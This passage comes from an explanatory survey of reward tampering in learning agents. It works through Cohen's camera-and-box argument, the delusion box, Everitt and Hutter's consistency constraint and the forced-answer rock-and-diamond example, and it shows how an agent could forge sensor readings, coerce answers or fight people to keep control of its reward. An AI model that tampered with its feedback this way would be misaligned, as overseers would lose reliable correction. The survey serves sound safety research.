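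The bound also applies better to broken sensors than to mistaken people. If everyone who tells the robot stories shares a prejudice, adding more storytellers doesn't help correct it. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational supervisors and biased evaluations probably require other assumptions.

The paper also reports a disagreement among safety researchers about assistance games. One side made the latent-goal argument. The other replied that an agent in such a game sees only the behaviour that the hidden reward produces, so it is as vulnerable as any reward learner. According to the paper's analysis, the answer depends on where the evidence comes from. The paper also gives a counterexample in which such an agent settles in a corrupt state.

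### The message and what it refers to

Cohen and colleagues (2022) analyse an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal. They argue that even if no reading has ever been false, the agent can never separate the message from its referent, the thing the message is about.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, which sets aside the problem of measurement. But the agent is a program on a computer, so someone has to point a camera at the box, convert the image into a number and send that number to the program. The agent then learns which actions raise the number it receives. It has to learn this from experience because nobody can give it a complete model of the real world the way they could give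 it the rules of chess.

Cohen says we can't simply tell the agent to make the world better because there is no clear way to turn that sentence and the agent's observations into a rule for choosing actions. Language models now act on written requests, but they learned what those requests mean from human text and human ratings, which are also intent channels.

Say that the box shows 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 on three days. On one hypothesis, $H_{\text{world}}$, the agent's reward is the number on the box, and so it depends on how good the world is. On the other, $H_{\text{signal}}$, its reward is whatever number arrives through the camera. Both predict the three readings with certainty, so the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each, is

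$$\frac{P(0.4,\,0.6,\,0.5 \mid H_{\text{world}})}{P(0.4,\,0.6,\,0.5 \mid H_{\text{signal}})} = \frac{1}{1} = 1$$

The odds between the hypotheses stay where the prior put them, and three million more days of ordinary observation would leave them there.

An experiment could break the tie. The agent could write a 1 on a sheet of paper and hold it in front of the camera. Suppose it expects 0.6 a day from honest work over the next 1,000 days, and gives $H_{\text{signal}}$ a probability of $p$. If its reward follows the box, a day spent on the experiment costs at most 0.6. If its reward follows the camera, it can leave the paper there and gain an extra 0.4 a day, or 400 in total. The experiment is worth trying if

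$$400\,p > 0.6\,(1-p)$$

which holds as soon as $p$ exceeds about 0.15 per cent. An agent that cared only about today would gain 0.4 at most and would need $p$ to be above 60 per cent. This is the attraction of myopia, or planning over short periods only, which Cohen and colleagues discuss among the possible remedies.

When the agent holds up the paper, the program receives a 1, because every number that reaches it comes through the camera. Such an experiment can refute a hypothesis about any earlier link in the chain, but not one about the last link. The result therefore favours intervening, and an agent that has learned this has a reason to stop people from taking the paper away. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe the general danger as an incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to control the supply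 of reward.

The 2022 argument concerns agents that plan over the long term in an environment they do not fully know, and it makes six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
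4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible and looks cheap under both.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game that it is possible to win.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent would hold up the paper. The other two concern whether it could then keep control if people objected. Most of these assumptions are judgements about what advanced agents will be like, and only the tie itself is a matter of proof. Designers might also break an assumption on purpose. For example, if they sealed the agent and its operator in a room until a task ended, they might be able to argue that, contrary to assumption 5, nothing the agent did to the outside world could affect its reward in time.

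### Does the tie extend to assistants?

Cohen and colleagues' concerns extend to inverse reinforcement learning. An assistant that watches its owner receives a record of what she does. "She put the pan on the hob" and "the record shows the pan on the hob" fit all past data equally well. If the assistant's goal is whatever would explain the recorded actions, it has a motive to alter the record, as the relocation argument requires. On this view it makes little difference whether the evidence consists of rewards or choices, because an agent that has to learn how its evidence arises will consider the possibility that its goal is a fact about the evidence.

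The extension is less secure than the original argument. A reward maximiser pursues whatever signal arrives, so testing the signal also tests what it should pursue. An assistant with a latent goal pursues something other than the signal. Its observation model predicts that a sheet of paper marked 1 will produce a reading of 1 whether its owner cares about the kitchen or about the reading. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is therefore 1 both before and during the experiment, and the assistant learns nothing by intervening.

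Whether the tie matters then depends on the prior. If the designers allow only candidate goals about pans and shelves, the signal hypothesis has a probability of zero and the tie does no harm. If they allow any goal that the assistant can represent, some probability will remain on the signal, and no evidence of this kind will remove it. The assistant may then hedge. Suppose it gives a 5 per cent probability to the signal being the goal, and forging the signal would raise it from 0.6 to 1 while making the kitchen 0.01 worse. Leaving aside the information the assistant would lose, forging gains 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 and loses 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, so it is worth doing. It would not be worth doing if it made the kitchen 0.05 worse. The message-and-referent argument therefore applies to latent-goal agents with broad enough priors, but it does not show that all of them have a motive to tamper.

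### Priors and trained agents

The same question about priors arises for ordinary reward learners. To state the signal hypothesis, an agent that had seen only chessboards would need a long description of a world it had never observed, with computers and memory cells. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its description, 20 extra bits reduce it to about one in a million. With the same rewards as before, the experiment would then be worthwhile only if the agent counted rewards over about 1.6 million steps. That is some 4,300 years if rewards come daily, but only 18 days if they come every second and the experiment takes a second. The prior would therefore have to be very strongly biased against the signal hypothesis to keep an agent that looks far enough ahead from running the experiment.

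Defenders of the argument reply that the chess player is a special case. A household assistant already has to know about cameras, phones and the people who use them, so the signal hypothesis adds little to what the assistant must describe. They also suspect that an agent that dismissed reasonable hypotheses without evidence would be bad at many other things. Designers might still be able to bias the agent against only the signal hypothesis, but they would first have to identify that hypothesis in whatever model the agent had learned.

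Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes a more basic objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In common training methods, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the system, strengthening whatever computations preceded a high value. A robot trained this way may come to care about clean pans, without thinking about reward at all, because cleaning pans preceded high rewards. If it never holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera, training never strengthens that behaviour, even though doing so would have produced a high reward.

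Byrnes's point about learned value functions supports a similar conclusion, because an agent that plans with such a function could predict that the paper would produce a 1 and still give the plan a low rating.

The usual reply appeals to unfamiliar tasks. A system that plays one new video game after another, with fifty attempts at each, can do well only by finding out what raises the score and then doing it. It must therefore be pursuing the score in some sense, whatever its deeper reasons, and it could apply the same strategy in the kitchen. Defenders can answer Byrnes's comparison with people who avoid addictive drugs by saying that much of what people want is inborn, so a person's indifference to artificial reward may reveal little about a machine whose goals come only from reward.

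The video games show that a capable system can treat a score as its target when the task calls for it, but not that it will do so when it has learned to care about something else. Even if trained agents do not want reward, the reward channel would still not be safe, because an agent may tamper with it to protect the goals it has already learned. How closely real trained systems resemble the idealised planner remains open, and a proof about the planner cannot settle it.

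### Goals that behaviour does not fix

An agent could have untampered sensors, no influence over its evidence and a perfect record of what a person would do in every situation, and still be unable to determine her goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by modelling a person as a reward function and a planner. Her reward function $R$ assigns a value to each action in each state. Her planner $p$, which contains all her rationality, habits and mistakes, turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$. The agent knows $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

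For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function, because one can choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. For example, suppose the owner of a house eats a biscuit every evening.

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Eating biscuits | She takes the option she values most |
| Not eating biscuits | She takes the option she values least |
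| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |

All three explanations predict a biscuit every evening, so the likelihood ratio between any two is 1. Watching her in new situations does not help, because a person with the opposite values and the opposite way of choosing would do the same thing everywhere. Inverse reinforcement learning has other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes no preference, and if a person always chose optimally, observing that person in enough different environments would resolve much of the remaining doubt.

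Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does little to separate her true goals from absurd alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Given any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour, a program can obtain the policy by running the planner on the reward function. A few more instructions convert the policy into an absurd pair, such as one in which the person values exactly what she does and nothing else. The absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A few instructions can also reverse both the planner and the reward function, so her true goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

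These proofs assume a reasonable programming language. In a language contrived for the purpose, a single symbol could stand for the right answer, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes this. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. An acceptable explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain why, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and arguments sometimes change their minds. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity fails to separate a goal from its opposite.

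What the agent needs is an assumption about how people choose. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no definite value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior over planners. For an agent that learns from behaviour, this is part of the observation model. Suppose the designers put 99 per cent on planners that pick what the person values and 1 per cent on planners that pick the opposite. If liking and disliking biscuits were equally likely beforehand, the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that its owner likes them. That number comes from the designers and not from the biscuits, and further evenings will not change it.

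Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and do not think that needing them makes the problem hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorem rules out learning goals from behaviour alone, but it does not imply that the necessary assumptions must be elaborate or that sensible ones lead to bad results. Asking the owner also requires assumptions, because speech is behaviour too. "I wish I could stop eating these" is evidence that the owner's goal is not to eat biscuits only if people who say such things usually mean them.

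The result also makes one kind of tampering harder to recognise. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and reward functions to define manipulation as pushing a person into situations where her behaviour serves her own goals badly. To apply this definition, an agent must already have the right planner and reward function for that person. A robot that wrongly believed its owner was rational and loved biscuits could leave biscuits all over the house and regard the result as a success.

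### Means mistaken for ends

People can also choose sensibly and still mislead an agent that makes the wrong assumption about them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, they are a terminal goal, something she wants for itself, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, they are an instrumental goal, a means to something else, and the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

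In a common method of learning rewards, a person compares two short sequences of events. The method assumes that her preference depends on the total reward within each sequence. In Marklund and colleagues' model she also takes account of what she expects to happen afterwards:

$$\text{assumed: } \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is her reward function and $V_*(s_T)$ is the value of the final state, which reflects the rewards she can expect from then on. If she compares single steps, and enough of them to link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns $V_*$ up to an additive constant, rather than $r$.

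They show the damage this can do in a world with three states, which we can picture as the life of someone who loves dinner parties. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day of chopping onions −1, and a party 20. A party can happen only after a day of chopping, and after each party she has to wait an average of 100 ordinary days before she can chop again. The best she can do is repeat this cycle, which earns her 19 every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day.

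Her choices show she would much rather chop onions than have an ordinary day, because chopping means a party is close. With these numbers, the method assigns a reward of 0 to chopping, about 1.2 to the party and about −18.6 to an ordinary day. A robot that maximises this learned reward keeps her chopping onions for ever, at a true reward of −1 a day, the worst possible result. A much smaller mistake has the same effect. If the robot had every reward right except that it valued chopping at 1, endless chopping would seem to earn 1 a day and the cycle with parties only about 0.21.

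No one has tampered with anything, and the comparisons accurately reflect what she prefers. More data would not help, because the method already has an unlimited amount. Marklund and colleagues prove their results about severe misalignment only for the three-state world and leave a more general theorem to future work. They expect similar problems wherever the best states occur rarely and an unpleasant step towards them can continue indefinitely. A method that modelled people's expectations might separate means from ends, but they doubt it could do so perfectly, and in the onion example even a small remaining error would keep the robot chopping.

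## Proofs that an objective over hidden goals removes the motive to tamper

The latent-goal argument began as an intuition about agents that care about the world and not about their readings. Between 2011 and 2021, several researchers developed it into proofs. The proofs support the argument, but each depends on conditions that were not part of the original intuition. Most of these conditions concern how the agent interprets its evidence.

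### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave the wireheading problem a simple general form. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and its environment, and every observation passes through it. With each action, the agent sends the box a small program, which the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the program changes nothing. The household robot would have a delusion box if it could put any picture on its own camera feed.

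They then ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. A reward maximiser programs it to deliver a reward of 1 for ever. If honest work earns an average of $\bar r$, this agent starts using the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. For honest work worth 0.6 a day, the threshold is about 71 per cent, and the agent can become more certain by exploring. An agent that wants to see a particular observation uses the box to show itself that observation. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly makes the box produce an easy sequence. An agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment is the only one that does not use the box constantly, because it learns little from a program it wrote itself.

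Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs. The knowledge-seeking agent would be no help with practical tasks such as cooking, but it is relevant here because it has access to the same delusion box as the other agents and has no lasting motive to use it.

### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looks for an agent that has a useful goal and still leaves the box alone. He starts with his own dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen, and he is glad that they are content. He judges their happiness by his mental model of the house, built from past observations, rather than by what he currently sees, so watching a film on television changes what he sees without changing his opinion of the dogs.

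His agent works in two steps. It infers a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations, and then computes utility from the variables in the model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

Each $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden variables. The agent weights the utility of each history by its probability, given everything the agent has done and seen.

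One of Hibbard's examples has three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them takes an unexpected value 1 per cent of the time. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly names the third. It can also overwrite both observations, but doing so would not change the hidden variable, and the agent would lose track of the pattern. After 50 steps without real observations, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the pattern has changed without the agent noticing. Hibbard proves that once this agent has learned the right model, it does not overwrite its observations.

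The proof covers only this example, not a general class of agents. It also relies on an unpredictable environment. In a fully predictable world, an agent with a correct model could work out the hidden variable without observing it, so it would have no reason to protect its observations, though it would still gain nothing by faking them.

This approach depends on an accurate model, as Hibbard accepts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). But he thinks that agents with bad models would have simpler problems first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This argument is fair for models of ordinary objects, but it works less well for models of how people give feedback, because an agent can be excellent at handling objects and still misread a person.

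### Learning the goal as well as the world

Hibbard's designer still has to write the utility function. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that learns it. The LessWrong discussion *value learners and wireheading* explains that this agent, called a value learner, has a probability distribution over utility functions and rules for updating it from past interactions. It can rate a possible future by averaging the utilities that the candidate functions assign to that future, weighted by each function's probability.

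The assistance game originated in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which turned value learning into a game between a human and a robot. A parameter $\theta$, drawn at random before play begins, describes what the human wants, and only she learns its value. At every step the two players share a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and $\theta$. Both earn more reward if the robot understands what the human wants, so she has a reason to act informatively and the robot has a reason to watch her.

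The robot cannot change $\theta$, which is set at random before its first move, but it can change what it will later believe about $\theta$. Whether it can gain by doing so depends on how its designers combine prediction and learning.

### Shifting the evidence towards an easier goal

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways in which an agent with a utility function over states might wirehead. In direct wireheading, the agent scores well simply because its sensors are in a certain condition. To see when this is impossible, split the state $s$ into the condition of the sensors, $d$, and everything else, $\check s$. If the utility function depends only on $\check s$, the value of an action is

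$$V_u(a) = \sum_{\check s} B(\check s \mid a)\, u(\check s)$$

where $B$ again stands for the agent's predictions. The sensors' condition has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing from changing it.

Defining utility over states does not by itself remove the motive to tamper, because sensors are part of the state. Such a utility function could value each state at whatever the reward sensor displays in it, and an agent with that function would seize the sensor. A utility function that ignores the sensors removes this motive. A slight dependence on the sensors does little harm, because if their condition can change the value of a state by at most 0.01, it can change the value of an action by at most 0.01.

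Indirect wireheading is the danger described in the relocation argument, in which the agent shifts the evidence towards an easier goal. Everitt and Hutter show how this happens in a value learner that uses reward readings as evidence and rates an action by

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,r} \bar u(s,r)\,B(r \mid s)\,B(s \mid a) \qquad\text{where}\qquad \bar u(s,r) = \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r)$$

The agent uses $B$ to predict the next state and the reading $r$ it will receive there. It uses a separate distribution, $C$, to infer what the reading implies about the utility function, and $\bar u(s,r)$ is the value it expects state $s$ to have given that reading. In $C$, a reading of $r$ in state $s$ rules out every candidate utility function that gives $s$ a value other than $r$.

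This value learner has a serious defect because it behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. Whatever the reading, every surviving candidate assigns the state a value equal to it. Their average, $\bar u(s,r)$, is therefore $r$, and $V(a)$ reduces to the expected reading.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the defect with chess. The agent is considering two utility functions, and the first one is correct.

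| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Agent has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can keep the position neutral, which is worth 0 under both functions, or lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. A reading of 1 after a loss fits only the second function, so the agent predicts that it will have lost and will be certain that losing is good. It therefore rates this plan at 1 and chooses it. The paper adds that agents which learn from a person's behaviour or advice have the same weakness, at least in their most straightforward versions.

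### A constraint that blocks the shift

The chess agent makes two incompatible assumptions. To predict the reading, it takes into account that it has fixed the sensor. To interpret the reading, it assumes that the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which the two agree. An action is consistency preserving if, in every state $s$ that it might lead to and for every reading $r$,

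$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

If the agent plans to lose deliberately with the sensor fixed at 1, it predicts a reading of 1 with certainty. But its distribution over utility functions gives that reading a probability of 1/3, the prior probability that losing is good. The two probabilities differ, so the constraint rules out the plan.

The constraint works because it stops an action from changing, on average, what the agent will believe about the goal. For any candidate $u$,

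$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) \;=\; \sum_r C(r \mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r \mid s,u)}{C(r \mid s)} \;=\; C(u)$$

The left-hand side is the probability the agent expects to assign to $u$ after the reading, and the right-hand side is the probability it assigns now. The agent can still learn, because the actual reading may favour one candidate. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not affect anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Everitt and Hutter adapted the principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which studies agents with an incentive to interfere in the choice of their own values.

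Under the constraint, the value of an action becomes

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

and the reading $r$ disappears, as it did for the agent with a known utility function. Losing on purpose is now worth $\tfrac23(-1) + \tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$ and the neutral position 0, so the chess agent plays on.

The designers only need to compare two of the agent's probabilities, so they do not have to list the forms that tampering might take or find the sensors in the agent's internal model. But they must start with a $C$ that matches $B$ whenever the sensors work. One method is to find a few states in which the sensors are certain to work. In each of these states, the predicted probability of a reading must equal the total prior probability of the utility functions that give that reading, which yields a set of equations for the prior. In a small simulation with ten utility functions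 and seven possible readings, two well-chosen states of this kind were enough. The reward maximiser always chose a state with a sensor stuck at the maximum, while the constrained agent usually had only states with working sensors left to choose from.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reading, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work. It removes the motive to tamper but does not prevent all damage. For example, an action that leaves the chess sensor stuck at 0 in a neutral position passes the test, because the expected reading there is 0 under both utility functions. Everitt and Hutter expect such accidents to be rare, since breaking a sensor usually takes deliberate effort that an agent with no motive to tamper would spend on something else.

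### Diagrams of what an agent can gain

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that act many times. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what in a decision problem. They call an agent a direct learner if it tries to maximise the intended reward and learns what that reward is from data its user provides. They count the assistance game as an example.

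A square in the diagram stands for a decision by the agent, a circle for an event or fact, and a diamond for a quantity that the agent maximises. A solid arrow from one item to another means that the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. Two rules then limit the motives an agent can have:

1. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a diamond.
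2. If every chain from that thing to a diamond passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative.

Suppose that a robot's objective is to have milk in the fridge, and that it can switch on the fridge light. The light helps the robot see whether to go to the shop, and it affects the milk only through that decision. By the second rule, the robot may want a brighter light but has no reason to want a misleading one.

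These diagrams can prove that a motive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow marks only a possible effect, which may be zero.

### Why a direct learner wants better data

The diagram for a direct learner has five ingredients. The hidden goal is $\Theta$, which is fixed before the agent acts. At each step $t$ there is a state $S_t$, an action $A_t$, some data $D_t$ from the user, and a reward $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta)$. The data depend on the goal and also on earlier states and actions, so the agent can influence them. The analysis therefore grants the causal argument that live channels are influenceable. It then makes three assumptions, each of which removes a set of arrows:

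1. The data are private to the agent, so they do not affect later states except through what the agent does (no arrow from $D$ to $S$).
2. The data are uninformative about how the state will change, because the user's goal does not itself affect the state (no arrow from $\Theta$ to $S$).
3. The rewards do not depend on the data (no arrow from $D$ to $R$).

Consider an agent that could use its first action to change the data $D_2$. The first assumption removes any arrow from $D_2$ to a state, and the third removes any arrow from $D_2$ to a reward. What remains is the dotted arrow into the agent's own later decisions. Every chain from the data to a reward therefore has this form:

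$$A_1 \to D_2 \dashrightarrow A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

By the second rule, the agent's only reason to influence $D_2$ is to make it more informative, which could mean informative about the goal or about how the world will change. The second assumption rules out the latter. This gives Claim 4 of the paper, that the only instrumental goal a direct learner may have for the user's data is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function.

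*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes a classical theorem in decision theory that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The paper adds that the theorem covers uncertainty about the world but not uncertainty about one's own values. A direct learner is uncertain about what another person wants, which is a fact about the world, so the theorem covers its uncertainty.

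Everitt and colleagues illustrate the claim in a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward program initially rewards rocks. The program switches to rewarding diamonds if the agent visits the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A direct learner that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the grid contained an untrustworthy source, the direct learner would not update on it.

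Claim 4 does not imply that the search for information will be pleasant for the user. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to learn more about her preferences. Such an agent is not wireheading, since it seeks accurate answers, but its owner would still want to stop it.

### When an assumption fails

Everitt and colleagues say that in many settings the assumptions may not hold fully, and they recommend judging each case separately.

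The privacy assumption fails when someone else reacts to the data. In the paper's example, an agent changes its own reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The household robot could face a similar situation with data if the owner's requests also go to a supermarket that delivers what she asks for. If the robot is nearly certain that she wants oat milk, it may forge a request to get some delivered. The robot learns nothing from the forgery and corrupts the record, but it expects the forgery to serve her goal.

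This assumption also fails in an assistance game where the human's actions both serve as the data and change the shared world. When the owner puts a pan on the hob, she provides evidence about her goal and also moves the pan. The robot may therefore have an incentive to influence her action because it affects where the pan ends up. As stated, Claim 4 does not cover such a game, even though the paper classes assistance games as direct learning. But the robot still evaluates the result by her hidden goal, so it would gain nothing from forging a thumbs-up that changed only its own record.

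The second assumption fails whenever people act on what they want. If the owner wants diamonds, she may go and dig for them, so the robot can use her answers to predict where she will be and which tools will be missing. It might then prefer an answer that reveals her plans for the afternoon to one that reveals her goal. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that modifies its own reward function because the user's reaction might tell it something useful. They also note that Shah and colleagues' method of inferring preferences from an intact vase relies on an effect of goals on states. The diagram behind Claim 4 has no arrow for this effect, so a robot in a real home will rarely satisfy the assumption exactly.

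If the third assumption fails, the original problem returns. Suppose the robot thinks its owner may ultimately want the thumbs-up itself. The chain $A_1 \to D_2 \to R_2$ then reaches a reward without passing through any later decision, so the robot has a direct reason to forge the data. This is the signal hypothesis from Cohen and colleagues' argument about messages and their referents. Everitt and Hutter raise the same problem for a utility function that values whatever the sensor displays. They suggest that this function's prior probability may be too small to matter, but their theorem does not prove it.

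### Rewards based on beliefs

Claim 4 describes an agent that sees the state directly, but the household robot sees only camera images. A photograph of milk can fool any reward function that takes images as input. Everitt and colleagues therefore develop Hibbard's proposal and give the reward function the agent's beliefs as input. A robot that has taped up the photograph knows what it did and still believes that the fridge is empty, so a reward for believing that there is milk stays at 0.

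The robot might then try to tamper with its own beliefs. It forms them with a predictive model, which turns its past actions and observations into a summary called a belief state, and a damaged model could lead it to believe there is milk everywhere. By Claim 9, the robot has no motive to cause such damage if the reward function is fixed, the model affects the world only through the robot's actions, and the robot chooses each action as if its present model would guide all its later decisions. Such a robot rates every possible future with its present model, so it gains nothing from the beliefs a damaged model would later produce.

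This solves the photograph problem only if the reward function correctly interprets the agent's beliefs. Suppose a model represents 90 per cent confidence that there is milk in the fridge as (0.9, 0.1), and after more training represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would then reward an empty fridge. Even if the encoding stays the same, the agent may look for belief states that the reward function misinterprets, much like hiding the dirty dishes in the oven. Everitt and colleagues find it encouraging that the agent has no motive to disturb its model, because the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs then stays stable and people can in principle learn to interpret it.

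The agent's beliefs must also represent the task. In one version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can cover them with pictures of diamonds, and adding a fifth picture removes them all. The agent's view is clear at the start and can become clear again, so representing the real diamonds' positions helps a model trained to predict observations. If no possible observation could reveal the real diamonds, training would not favor representing them.

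### What a hidden goal refers to

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a more general difficulty in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern latent variables in their own model of the world, such as a friend's happiness or the health of a forest. An artificial agent may model the same world very differently. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the agent's model, if any, correspond to the ones people care about.

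Hibbard's own design has a version of this problem. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the designer has to describe what matters and rely on the agent to find something in its model that fits. In his example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. If none or several fit, the agent could fail. He expects designers who know the physical world to write descriptions that are flexible enough, perhaps using names, photographs and recordings to pick out a person.

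Suppose the household robot's owner wants fresh milk. The robot's model might contain the number of bacteria in the milk, the date printed on the carton and the owner's expression when she drinks it. None of these exactly matches the owner's idea of freshness. If the robot uses the printed date to measure freshness, it can succeed by printing a new one. This looks like tampering to the owner, but it achieves the goal as the robot has defined it.

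The proofs about motives assume that the goal variable already refers to the right thing, and show that the agent has no reason to deceive itself about its value. They don't help with making the variable refer to the right thing in the first place. If it refers to the wrong thing, the agent can be entirely honest about its evidence and still be useless. It is worse for the variable to refer to part of an intent channel, because that violates the third assumption of Claim 4 and gives the agent a motive to tamper.

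### Rocks, diamonds and a forced answer

A small calculation shows how much the protection depends on the observation model. A robot's owner wants either rocks or diamonds, and the robot considers the two equally likely. It has time to carry out only one plan. Collecting rocks is worth 10 if she wants rocks and 0 otherwise. Collecting diamonds, which are harder to find, is worth 4 if she wants diamonds and 0 otherwise.

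If the robot does not ask, its best plan is to collect rocks, which is worth an average of 5. If it asks and she answers truthfully, half the time it will hear "rocks" and earn 10, and half the time it will hear "diamonds" and earn 4. Asking is therefore worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = 7$$

The robot calculates 7 only if it takes into account that it will act on the answer. Everitt and colleagues warn programmers against the tempting shortcut of settling on a best guess about the goal from past data and judging all future plans by it. A robot built that way would calculate no benefit from asking.

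The robot can also force its owner to say "rocks" regardless of what she wants. How attractive this option is to the robot depends on what it predicts she will say and what it will conclude from her answer.

| The robot's view of forced answers | Chance it expects of hearing "rocks" | Its belief in rocks after hearing "rocks" | Value it puts on forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows that the answer is forced | 1 | 1/2 | 5 |
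| It wrongly believes that forced answers stay truthful | 1/2 | 1 | 7 |
| It foresees the forced answer but takes it at face value | 1 | 1 | 10 |

A robot that knows the answer is forced learns nothing from it. After forcing an answer, it would collect rocks and expect 5, which it could have had without speaking to her, so it asks honestly. Even if asking carried a penalty of more than 2, it would collect rocks without forcing an answer, because forcing adds nothing to that plan.

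A robot that believes forced answers stay truthful expects to hear "diamonds" half the time even after applying force. It rates forcing at 7, the same as asking, so it sees no reason to corrupt the answer and no reason to avoid doing so. If the owner were in the garden and asking politely took slightly more effort, the robot would force the answer. It would then always hear "rocks", become certain that she wants them, and earn an average of 5 while expecting 7.

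A robot that foresees the forced answer and still takes it at face value expects to become certain of the goal that yields 10. It therefore prefers forcing to asking, though it too actually gets an average of 5. It makes the same mistake as the chess agent that threw its game. It now believes "rocks" with probability 1/2, but it already knows that it will believe "rocks" with probability 1 after forcing the answer. Everitt and Hutter's constraint would rule out forcing, because the robot predicts the answer "rocks" with probability 1, while the assumptions it uses to interpret the answer give "rocks" a probability of 1/2.

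The constraint does not rule out a robot that thinks forced answers are truthful, because that robot uses the same probabilities to predict and to interpret, and its expected belief after forcing is still 1/2. Consistency limits the value any robot can expect from an answer to at most 7, the value of knowing the truth. Reducing the value of a forced answer to 5 requires a correct observation model. An agent that treats observations only as evidence about a hidden goal is therefore protected to the extent that it correctly models how its own actions affect those observations and uses that model both to predict and to learn.

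The 2016 agent needed a rule against certain actions because it interprets every reading as if its sensors worked. The direct learner of 2021 needs no such rule because its likelihood, $P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta, S_t, A_t)$, includes the state and the agent's own action, so the agent can treat a forced answer as forced. Everitt and Hutter had considered this approach. They wrote that if designers could specify how every condition of the sensors distorts the reward, the agent could aim at the undistorted reward. They thought this would probably solve the problem directly, but feared that writing the specification would be too hard in most settings. Claim 4 assumes such a specification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a likelihood that treats people as roughly rational in pursuing their goals, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it does not describe data the agent has tampered with.

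## Counterexamples where the agent misreads its evidence

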